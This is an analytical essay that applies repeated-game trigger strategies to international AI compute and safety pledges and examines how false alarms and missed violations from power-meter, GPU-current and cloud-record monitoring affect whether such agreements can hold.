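# Trigger Strategies for Enforcing AI Compute and Safety Pledges under Noisy Monitoring

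## Why pledges without an enforcer rest on the threat of punishment

In game theory, a trigger strategy is a rule for keeping an agreement that no court enforces. Each party complies until a specified signal appears, then punishes the other, either for a set time or permanently. Economists developed the idea for rival firms that want to keep prices high without a contract. It also applies to states and competing AI developers that promise one another to limit the computing power they use for AI or to follow certain safety rules. Usually no authority can enforce these promises, so each party keeps its own because a breach would end the other's restraint. But neither can monitor the other perfectly, so a party that complied will sometimes appear to have cheated, and a real breach will sometimes go unnoticed. Whether an agreement survives depends a good deal on how often these errors happen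 and how the parties respond to them.

Two powers might each promise to keep every training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, below a fixed size. Size is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of this kind for a coalition led by the United States and China. It forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². This ceiling is low. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation. Others would set the ceiling higher. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) name a number, and their strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

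The case is still hypothetical, since Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described what Washington expected from its new dialogue with Beijing on "superintelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists methods for testing models before release, human control over the technology, and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but no compute limit.

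### A single encounter

Suppose first that the two powers choose only once, each without seeing what the other does. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | The other power complies | The other power violates |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from complying | 1 | −0.5 |
| Payoff from violating | 1.5 | 0 |

Violating pays 1.5 instead of 1 if the other power complies, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other power violates, so violating is better by half a unit whatever the other does. Both powers therefore violate and get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by complying. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the half unit that a power gains by violating alone is the temptation, g.

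Two papers explain why the payoffs would fall in this order. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone loses security at once, while the danger from systems that nobody can control comes later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives the same order from the chance of catastrophe, the share of control each country would win and the cost of development. Gan's baseline payoffs are 3.2 for advancing alone, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. If these are rescaled so that mutual restraint is worth 1 and a race 0, the temptation is about 0.47. Its closeness to 0.5 does not confirm either number, since Gan states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control behind the figures.

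Some analysts doubt that the game is a prisoner's dilemma at all. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of security processors that would let the owner of an AI chip prove how it has run, argue that it could be a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to comply as long as the other does. They set mutual compliance at 1 and victory in an AI race at U(W). The first violator wins the race with probability P(W|D), a catastrophe ruins both sides with probability P(doom), and the loser gets nothing. Violating is then unattractive whenever

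U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the first violator would need better than a 74 percent chance of winning.

Aarne and Petrie, however, build retaliation into their model. They assume that the other side abandons the agreement once it detects a breach, and quick detection keeps P(W|D) low. If the other side never responded and the violator were certain to win, the product would be 1.35 and the dilemma would return. A power would keep its word without a threat only if it feared the race too much to enter one even when certain of winning. At U(W) = 1.5, the inequality requires a P(doom) above one third for this to hold.

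### What repetition changes

Two powers with AI programmes choose whether to keep their pledges every month, or however often each can see what the other did and react. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) explain that when parties meet repeatedly, the fear of retaliation can lead to outcomes that a single encounter would never produce. How much that fear affects a party's choice depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the party gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a unit of payoff is worth 0.9 now if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives the period after.

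The simplest threat is grim trigger, a trigger strategy whose punishment never ends: comply as long as everyone has complied, and after a single violation violate for ever. The classic source is Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Assume for the moment perfect monitoring, so that each power learns without error what the other did last period. A power that always complies collects 1 in every period:

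1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A power that violates collects 1.5 now and 0 from then on. Complying is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, which means δ ≥ 1/3. For any temptation g the condition is

g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The incentive constraint requires the future loss from violating to be at least as large as the immediate gain. At δ = 0.9, the loss is 9 and the gain is 0.5, so the constraint holds easily. Fudenberg and Maskin use a version of the dilemma in which the cutoff for δ is 1/2, which the formula gives when the immediate gain from violating equals the value of one period of mutual compliance.

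The parties must also be willing to carry out the threat. In this example they are, because once both powers expect violation, a power that returned to complying on its own would get −0.5 instead of 0. Friedman showed more generally that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the single encounter, because they can threaten to fall back on that equilibrium.

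The folk theorem goes further. In its modern form, if two players are patient enough, repetition can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. In the example, that lowest payoff is 0. The theorem is partly good news for treaties, but it covers many outcomes besides mutual compliance. Suppose one power always complies while the other breaks the limit every fifth period. The complying power averages 0.7 per period and the other 1.1. Both are above 0, so sufficiently patient powers could sustain this lopsided bargain too. They could also race forever. The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but doesn't predict which one the parties will reach.

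The length of a period implies an assumption about how quickly the other power responds. If the violator collects 1.5 for k periods before that response, the condition for compliance becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. With periods of a year and δ = 0.9, the agreement holds with a delay of ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and fails at eleven. With δ = 0.5, it holds with a delay of one year and fails at two. The ten-year figure is suspiciously high because a violator in this game gains the same half unit every year and never builds a lead. That poorly describes a secret AI programme that aims at breakout, a decisive advantage before anyone can respond.

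### What the argument takes for granted

The parties must expect to choose again, with no known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin recall the standard result that in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed and known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is violation in every round. Both parties violate in the last round because no later punishment is possible. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they violate in that round too, and so on back to the first. Gan examines a plan under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. If the pause were their whole relationship, the same reasoning would lead both to violate it from the start. However, Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance that one's opponent is "irrational" in a suitable way can restore cooperation in a long but finite game. A pause that leads into a further agreement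 also avoids the problem, because it has no true last round.

A government must also care enough about the future for the threat of punishment to work. It may not, because it is impatient or because it doubts that the contest will continue. If it weights next year at 0.9 but believes that with probability x a technical breakthrough will settle the contest first, whatever it does now, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × (1 − x). In the example, it stops complying once x exceeds about 63 percent. On this argument, even a patient government has little reason to comply if it expects superintelligence to settle the contest very soon.

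Lastly, the punishment has to hurt the violator, and someone has to be willing to impose it. In Gan's model nobody can stop or punish an advance once it has succeeded, so a response deters only if it arrives in time to save the other side's position. The powers may also be less willing to punish than grim trigger suggests. Mutual violation is an equilibrium, but both powers lose 1 in every period, so they could agree to start again soon after a breach, and a violator who expects this has little to fear. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that threats which also hurt the punisher may be implausible for this reason, and that in many games the prospect of renegotiation reduces how much cooperation the parties can sustain.

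### Compute pledges and safety pledges

A compute pledge limits a quantity, and chip records or electricity use can help show whether a run took 8 × 10²³ FLOP or 3 × 10²⁴. A safety pledge promises conduct, and the parties may disagree about whether someone has kept it even when they agree on every fact. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. Two governments could watch the same operation, in which an officer has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, and disagree about whether the officer took part in the decision.

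The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both attached duties to compute thresholds. Compute is measurable, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to confirm that developers report their training compute accurately or disclose every relevant run. Developers could also get around a threshold by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), by fine-tuning an existing model, or by splitting a run across sites that report separately.

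The size of a training run is also only a proxy for danger, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it unlikely to remain a sufficient one. A power could keep a compute pledge while better algorithms made its permitted runs more dangerous every year. Scher and colleagues therefore supplement their compute limits with restrictions on research, to be checked partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Their treaty contains both kinds of pledge, but the evidence of compliance is much weaker for the research restrictions.

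However, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing language models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, a party gains little or nothing by breaking a safety pledge while others keep it, and weaker evidence may be enough to keep that party to its pledge. This seems plausible for practices that protect the developer itself, such as guarding a model against theft, but much less so for a long round of testing that delays a product while a rival sells its own.

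### When the parties cannot be sure

Neither kind of pledge can be monitored perfectly. Each party sees a signal, such as an unexplained load on a power grid or an inspector's report, and treats it as an alarm if it is bad enough. The false-alarm rate, p, is the chance of an alarm in a period when everyone complies. The detection rate, q, is the chance of an alarm in a period when one party violates its pledge, so the chance of missing the violation is 1 − q.

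Monitoring is public when all parties see the same signal, as when a joint inspectorate publishes its findings, and private when each party sees its own signal and does not know what the others saw. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would have some of each, with a common technical body alongside independent American and Chinese intelligence work. Under private monitoring, a power that begins to punish on evidence only it has seen looks just like a violator to the other side.

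Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove a version of the folk theorem for noisy public signals, again for players who discount the future very little. Their central condition is that the signals make it possible to distinguish one player's deviation from another's. Separate inspections of each country's data centres might meet this condition, but a count of chips missing from the world market would not, because either power could have taken them.

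With perfect monitoring, the threat in grim trigger deters violations, so the punishment never happens and the parties may as well make it as harsh as they can. With noisy monitoring, the punishment does happen. Suppose that the threat works and both powers comply. Every alarm is then false, and both powers can work that out. But if they ignored alarms for that reason, a violation would bring no punishment, and each power would again face the choice between 1 and 1.5. To maintain the threat, they have to act on alarms that they have good reason to believe are false. A power that has never exceeded the limit can therefore see its rival restart the forbidden runs under a rule that both of them agreed to.

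## What false alarms and missed violations do to an agreement

Even if two powers always comply, their agreement loses value each time they punish a false alarm. Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a missed violation a Type II error. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms for the two ways a rule that punishes on statistical evidence can go wrong. To calculate the loss from false alarms, suppose that one public alarm may sound at the end of each period. It cannot show who violated, so both powers stop complying when it sounds.

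The round numbers in this example are not based on measurements. The two powers review compliance every quarter. Each weights the next quarter at δ = 0.95, or about 0.81 over a year. A government would have roughly this discount factor if it weighted next year at 0.9 and saw a one-in-ten chance that a breakthrough would settle the contest before then. The temptation is g = 0.5, as before. The false-alarm rate is p = 0.05 per quarter and the detection rate is q = 0.5. The likelihood ratio, L = q/p, is therefore 10, so an alarm is ten times as likely after a violation as after compliance.

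The first false alarm comes after 1/p = 20 quarters on average, or five years, but the timing varies widely. The chance of no false alarm is 0.95¹², or 54 percent, over three years and 13 percent over ten. A power that violates once escapes notice half the time, while one that violates in every quarter of a year escapes notice about 6 percent of the time.

### Ending the agreement at the first alarm

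Under grim trigger, both powers comply until the alarm sounds and then violate for ever. Let V be the value of this agreement to each power, expressed as an average per quarter, so that uninterrupted compliance is worth 1 and permanent violation 0. The current quarter has weight 1 − δ in this average and yields 1. The future has weight δ. With probability 1 − p the alarm stays silent and the powers face the same prospects as before. With probability p it sounds, and they get 0 from then on. So

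V = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p)V, which gives V = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

In the example V = 0.05/0.0975, or about 0.51. Nearly half the value of the agreement is gone, although neither power ever breaks it.

A power that violates for one quarter gains g in that quarter and raises the chance of an alarm from p to q. If the alarm sounds, it loses V. Compliance pays if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(q − p)V, or equivalently g ≤ δ(q − p)/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

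The right-hand side is about 4.4 in the example, so the threat is almost nine times as strong as needed to deter a temptation of 0.5. Repeated violations don't benefit the violator either, since it faces the same choice in each quarter before the alarm sounds.

Under noisy monitoring, more patience makes grim trigger worse, whereas under perfect monitoring it could only help the agreement. At δ = 0.99 the value falls to 0.17, and at δ = 0.999 to 0.02. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lectures, that the value goes to 0 as δ approaches 1. This happens because the alarm is certain to sound eventually, and a very patient power puts most of the weight on what happens afterward.

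The detection rate q does not appear in the formula for V because neither power violates, so there are no violations to miss. It matters only for whether the threat is strong enough to keep both powers from violating.

### How much punishment deterrence needs

Grim trigger is wasteful because it punishes far more than deterrence requires. Let H be the harm that an alarm brings to each power, measured in quarters of compliance and discounted to the moment when the power decides whether to violate. Violating raises the chance of suffering H by q − p, so it does not pay as long as

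(q − p)H ≥ g.

The smallest harm that deters is H = g/(q − p), which is 0.5/0.45 or about 1.11 quarters' worth of compliance. A power that complies still suffers this harm with probability p in every quarter. Its expected cost is pH = pg/(q − p), and dividing top and bottom by p turns this into g/(L − 1). With the best punishment, then, the agreement is worth

V = 1 − g/(L − 1).

In the example this is 1 − 0.5/9, or 0.944. Wolitzky gets the same result for a partnership between two workers, with payoffs twice those used here.

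The discount factor drops out because a more patient power minds a permanent breakdown more, so a smaller chance of one is enough to deter it, and the two effects cancel. Patience still determines whether the powers can threaten enough harm, because the most they can lose is the whole future of the agreement. That loss is enough exactly when grim trigger deters, which in the example requires δ of at least 0.54, compared with one third under perfect monitoring. "More patient" here means giving more weight to later quarters while the length of the quarter and the alarm stay the same. Shortening the quarter is a different change, and *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that it can make cooperation harder.

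The formula also implies that L must exceed 1 + g, however patient the powers are. If L falls to 1 + g, the agreement is worth nothing, so the threat to end it deters nobody. With g = 0.5, the alarm must be more than 1.5 times as likely to sound after a violation as after compliance. This standard is not demanding, but it rises with the temptation to violate. If violating for one quarter gained a power nine times the value of a quarter's compliance, the alarm in the example would not be good enough at any level of patience.

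The simplest milder punishment is a suspension of fixed length. After an alarm both powers violate for T quarters, ignore any further alarms during that time, and then return to compliance. The value becomes

V = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δp(1 − δᵀ)).

With a suspension of one quarter, V is 0.955. This is higher than 0.944, but the pledge would collapse because both powers would see that they gain by violating it. A power loses about 0.91 in a suspended quarter, and violating raises the chance of that loss by 0.45, so the expected loss from violating is 0.41, less than the gain of 0.5. A power that violated whenever its rival was complying would average 1.02 per quarter, compared with 0.955 if it complied.

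With a two-quarter suspension, the harm rises to about 1.70 and the expected loss from violating to 0.76, which is more than enough to deter a violation. The agreement is then worth 0.915. The powers comply for an average of 20 quarters, suspend the agreement for two, and start again.

The remaining gap between 0.915 and 0.944 arises because a two-quarter suspension is slightly too long and a one-quarter suspension is too short. The powers could close it by suspending for one quarter after every alarm and drawing lots in public to add a second quarter about one time in four. They could also let most alarms pass and end the agreement permanently after about 6 percent of them, a rule that Wolitzky calls tolerant grim trigger. This rule is also worth 0.944, and the agreement would last some 80 years on average. These calculations treat the threshold for an alarm as fixed. *The Green-Porter model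 and APS(1986)* (2005) summarises a 1983 result of Porter's that permanent punishment is often best if the parties can also choose how bad a signal must be to count as an alarm.

Wolitzky proves that 0.944 is the maximum for rules under which both powers always act alike. He also explains why letting them act differently would not restore full efficiency. Punishing without waste would require transferring value from one power to the other after an alarm. Because this alarm is equally strong evidence against both, a transfer would strengthen the giver's reason to comply but weaken the recipient's. Deterrence based on this alarm therefore has to destroy some value.

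These limits apply to public strategies, in which each party's choices depend only on signals that everyone has seen. Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, constructed an equilibrium for partnerships with only two public signals, and it does better than the best symmetric equilibrium in public strategies. Kandori and Obara (2003), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found more generally that parties can sometimes gain a great deal by also basing their choices on their own past actions. So 0.944 is not an absolute limit, but a treaty could hardly use such a strategy openly, because each government's response would depend on what that government had secretly done.

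### Fewer false alarms or fewer missed violations

The two error rates affect the agreement differently. The following variations on the example keep δ at 0.95 and g at 0.5. The ceiling is 1 − g/(L − 1).

| p | q | L | Average wait for the first false alarm | Shortest suspension that deters | Value with that suspension | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 quarters | 2 quarters | 0.915 | 0.944 |
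| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 quarters | 2 quarters | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 quarters | 2 quarters | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 quarters | 3 quarters | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 3.3 quarters | 15 quarters | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.9 quarters | none | – | – |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 18 | 20 quarters | 1 quarter | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 20 quarters | 4 quarters | 0.850 | 0.875 |
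| 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 quarters | none at δ = 0.95 | – | 0.5, with more patience |

Raising p from 0.05 to 0.30 while q stays at 0.5 cuts the agreement to a quarter of its full value and makes suspensions so long that the powers comply less than a fifth of the time. At p = 0.35 the agreement fails altogether. The alarm is still informative, since it sounds more often after a violation than after compliance. But deterrence now requires a harm of 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3 times the quarterly value of compliance, and compliant powers would suffer it 35 percent of the time. They would lose about 1.17 per quarter, which is more than compliance is worth. Greater patience cannot help, because the largest temptation that grim trigger can deter rises only to 0.15/0.35, or 0.43, as δ approaches 1.

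The last row fails for a different reason. Its alarm meets the standard, since L = 2 is above 1.5, but with q = 0.1 it misses nine violations in ten. The threatened punishment would have to be very large to make up for that. At δ = 0.95 even permanent punishment falls just short, because a violator's expected loss from it is 0.49 and the gain from violating is 0.5. A discount factor of 0.953 would be enough. More patience can therefore sustain an agreement despite a low detection rate if false alarms are rare enough, but it did not help with the alarm at p = 0.35.

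The rows with L = 5 have the same ceiling, although one alarm sounds twice as often as the other. The powers could turn the more sensitive alarm into the less sensitive one by tossing a coin after each alarm and ignoring half of them. They would then suffer false alarms half as often but need suspensions of four quarters instead of two. This follows from a general result of Kandori's from 1992, which Wolitzky sets out. If the parties can randomize, they can sustain with a more informative signal anything they could sustain with a less informative one, because they can add the noise themselves.

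The ceiling depends only on L, so halving the false-alarm rate raises it as much as doubling the detection rate. Either change would lift it from 0.944 to 0.974 in the example. But the detection rate q cannot exceed 1, while the false-alarm rate p can keep falling. With no false alarms, an alarm that caught only one violation in ten would sustain full compliance without loss, given a discount factor of at least 0.83. An alarm that caught every violation would not sustain any compliance if it also sounded in 70 percent of quarters without a violation.

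If a missed violation gains the violator only half a unit and leaves the rest of the game unchanged, as assumed here, monitors should probably worry more about false alarms than about missed violations. But if one missed violation can produce a breakout, a low detection rate is far more dangerous than in this comparison.

### Punishing the innocent

As long as the threat of suspension deters violations, every alarm is false, and the powers must suspend compliance even though both know the alarm is false. Green and Porter (1984) found the same thing in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, which models a cartel whose members start a price war whenever the market price falls too low. The price wars happen even though no firm ever cheats and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand.

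Two sensible governments may have reason to react even to a false alarm. Green and Porter argue that if firms did not react to low prices, then in all the other periods restraint would stop being each firm's best choice.

With two-quarter suspensions, the powers could ignore about 36 percent of alarms and complying would still be in their interest. Ignoring that many would bring the agreement to its ceiling of 0.944. But they would have to choose those alarms at random. If they ignored an alarm whenever they concluded that nobody had violated the agreement, they would ignore every alarm, because in equilibrium they always conclude this.

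Neither power gains by being lenient alone, but if both agreed to cancel a two-quarter suspension as it began, each would gain about 1.8 quarters' worth of compliance. Both would also know that no one had deserved the punishment. Farrell and Maskin raised this problem of renegotiation, and Green and Porter's argument does not remove it. That argument shows why the powers should want a rule that they will follow after an alarm, but not that they will follow it when the time comes.

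Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to noisy public signals. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008) had subjects play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with varying amounts of noise. Among the threshold strategies tested, the one that best fitted the subjects' choices depended only on the most recent signal. This is only modest evidence against the idea that people disregard alarms, because the subjects had no reason to be certain that their partners were cooperating and may have been reacting out of ordinary suspicion. Payoffs fell as the noise increased, but at high levels of noise subjects earned more than the theoretical maximum, so some of them probably cooperated even when the threat of punishment was too weak to make cooperation worthwhile.

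Governments would also have reason to suspect each other. Each power can be certain that every alarm is false only if it knows the other's payoffs, and no government can be sure that its rival's temptation is only 0.5. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its rival violated the agreement in a given quarter. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, an alarm raises that estimate to about 9 percent. A starting estimate of 10 percent would rise to about 53 percent. Some doubt about the rival therefore makes the punishment easier to carry out, though a government that starts with little doubt should still think most alarms are false.

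Anti-doping officials, by contrast, punish an athlete because they believe the athlete is probably guilty. Capitaine and colleagues describe the Athlete Biological Passport, under which officials track an athlete's biological markers over time and impose sanctions once the record makes clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely. Two powers could not copy this standard and expect full compliance. If both were certain to comply, no alarm could justify a belief in guilt, so there would be no suspensions, and each power would gain by violating. A clause that required a finding of probable guilt could at best support an agreement that the powers sometimes broke. To make compliance the better choice in every quarter, they would have to agree in advance that an alarm alone starts a suspension, whatever they believe about each other at the time.

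## How accurately compliance with compute and safety pledges can be observed

The example assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a detection rate of 0.5. How close real monitoring comes to these rates depends on what the parties can observe, and for most signals nobody has measured both. The most useful figures concern electricity. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal that a data centre was training a model when the operator had declared only inference, which means running a finished model for users.

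When many chips train a model together, they compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no shared cycle because requests keep joining and leaving the queue. The frequency of the training cycle drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It divides a five-minute window of power data into short overlapping frames, measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame, and scores the best slowly changing frequency path across the frames. The method flags the window as training if its score is higher than 99 percent of the scores from simulated inference, which sets the false-alarm rate at 1 percent per window.

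In simulated power records, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs per five-minute window when the operator did not try to hide them. A fixed-frequency test caught 98 percent of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23 percent when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 percent, so the method would be almost useless for a treaty that relied on ordinary electricity records.

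An operator can make training harder to detect by disguising it. The most effective disguise in the study hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but in small-scale experiments it required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. The extra computation helps deterrence even when the monitor misses the training, because it reduces the temptation to violate.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so Kimpson and colleagues also ran a test that accumulates evidence from one window to the next. It caught 44 percent of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. They designed the test to have at most a 0.1 percent chance of ever flagging an innocent facility. In 2,000 simulated innocent days it gave three false alarms, or 0.15 percent, which is consistent with that limit. Watching for longer than a day would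 add little, because the evidence did not grow on average for 25 of the 200 disguised runs, and the test would probably never catch those.

These rates are very good for a single facility. With q = 0.87 and p = 0.001, the likelihood ratio L is 870, compared with 10 in the example.

### Alarms from innocent work

The false-alarm rate is the least certain of these figures. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but had to build the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real power records. The 1 percent and 0.1 percent rates hold only if innocent facilities behave like the inference model.

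Some regular cycles will not come from training. Servers that only process incoming prompts may repeat the same steps in a regular cycle, and so may a large batch of offline work. Computing unrelated to AI can have a similar rhythm, and so can the hardware itself. On a single A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, the chip's power management produced a slow oscillation within the range of frequencies that the method searches.

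False alarms of this sort are not spread evenly across facilities. A data centre with a steady innocent cycle might set off the alarm in most windows, while another might never do so. Accumulating evidence over a day would make this worse, because the longer an innocent cycle persists, the more it looks like a training run. Astronomers who search for gravitational waves keep lists of frequencies that their own instruments produce, and inspectors could do the same for each data centre. However, they would need access to the facility to make the list, and they could no longer look for training runs at the listed frequencies.

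This alarm is also a poor match for most compute pledges. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted allows a monitored run of 10²³ FLOP and forbids one of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the power meter responds to both. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that judging the size of a run requires measuring total energy, and that this gives only a loose bound on the amount of computation when the operator is trying to deceive. Their method is better suited to a ban on all training at a given facility than to a cap on the size of a run.

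### Measuring at the chip

Sensors closer to the chip pick up a cleaner signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), a classifier using physical signals from a graphics processor (GPU) detected 94 to 100 percent of undisguised training. This kind of classifier learns from examples of both training and permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of training. Kimpson clamped a probe to one GPU's power supply, recorded the current while the GPU ran the work its operator had declared, and set an alarm for readings that looked different.

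On the day of the test, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. These results were measured rather than simulated, but the false alarm figure is weaker than it looks because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It served users for less than half an hour without a false alarm, which is too short a period to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce more than 1,100 an hour, which is far too many.

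Kimpson also shows that error rates carry over poorly from one setting to another. He applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings. When the GPU was just reading prompts, one version flagged every window as training. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of those windows but completely missed one of the disguised training runs. A verifier could not have predicted these results from the classifiers themselves.

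Kimpson's own monitor depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. When he left out the recordings of idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice at once. With another faulty set of recordings, however, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms. From outside, this looks exactly like a good monitor watching a compliant operator, so two powers that see a low false-alarm rate (p) might have a detection rate (q) of zero. Kimpson's remedy is to run some known training from time to time and check that the alarm sounds, although he found that undisguised training can still set off a monitor that misses disguised training.

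### From one facility to a whole agreement

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window, one compliant facility produces about 2.9 false alarms a day, or more than a thousand a year, so no agreement could suspend compliance after every alarm.

The day-long test has a much lower false-alarm rate, but an agreement covers many facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Not all of them do AI work, but the estimate probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites, and companies have built many more since. If an agreement covered 500 facilities and inspectors restarted the test every morning, with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm at each facility each day, they would get a false alarm every two days on average, or about 46 a quarter. The chance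 of a week without one would be about 3 percent.

If the powers apply the test to 500 facilities and suspend the agreement after any alarm, the test cannot deter violations. At least one alarm is practically certain every quarter whether or not anyone violates, so p and q are both close to 1, and so is L. For a single facility, the same test gives L = 870.

Restarting every morning is unnecessary, because the 0.1 percent limit applies however long the test runs. Suppose inspectors restart it once a quarter instead. Suppose also that false alarms at different facilities are independent, and that a violator hides one well-disguised run at one site, where the chance of catching it is 0.87. With N facilities,

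p = 1 − 0.999ᴺ and q = 1 − 0.13 × 0.999ᴺ⁻¹.

The value of the agreement then depends heavily on N. The temptation is still 0.5, and the last column gives the ceiling 1 − g/(L − 1).

| Monitored facilities | p per quarter | q per quarter | L | Highest value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 18 | 0.97 |
| 335 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 2.3 | 0.63 |
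| 1,325 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.3 | none |

With 50 facilities, the false-alarm rate is almost exactly 0.05, as in the example. Beyond about 1,000 facilities, L falls below 1.5 and the agreement fails no matter how patient the powers are. Pilz and Heim's estimate ranges from below this threshold to above it. The detection rate also rises as N grows, but only because a false alarm at another facility sometimes triggers punishment of an actual violator.

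For p to stay at 0.05 with 500 facilities, each facility could have a false alarm only about once in 9,700 quarters. The powers could set a threshold strict enough to achieve this rate, but they would have trouble confirming it. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was that low would require about 29,000 facility-quarters without a single false alarm, or nearly 15 years of data from all 500 facilities. The powers would therefore have to rely on a model of how compliant facilities behave, which is the area with the least evidence.

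An alarm is much more useful as a reason to inspect a particular site than as grounds for suspension. If inspectors know that one of the 500 facilities is hiding a run and restart the test daily, an alarm at a facility raises the probability that it is the one from 0.2 percent to about 64 percent. Kimpson recommends treating alarms this way, as nuclear inspectors treat anomalies, so that a false alarm leads only to a visit.

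### Runs split between cloud providers

A developer could also appear to stay below a compute limit by dividing one large run among several accounts or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect this with records they mostly keep already. For each job, a provider records the amount of computation, its speed, the data traffic between machines and the customer's identity. If any of the first three exceeds a threshold, the job counts as potential training. The system then adds up each customer's potential training jobs and refers the customer for inspection if the total or the combined speed is too high.

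They base their case for a high detection rate on reasoning rather than experiment. They argue that an operator can disguise a training run by adding activity to it, but cannot remove the computation that the run needs. They admit one exception, a run whose parts could train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. They also accept that the system will miss very slow runs. They count it as a success if it forces a hidden project to take three years or more, because they expect the rest of the field to have advanced by then.

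Seferis and Fist give no false-alarm rate and deliberately tolerate a high one. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest flagging jobs at 10²⁴, or 1 percent of the forbidden computation. A big weather simulation might also be flagged, since exceeding a single threshold is enough. They reply that only a few companies can afford frontier training and that a few unnecessary inspections would cost little. This is reasonable for a national regulator, but if each referral risked suspending a treaty, tolerating as many false alarms could leave the treaty worth very little.

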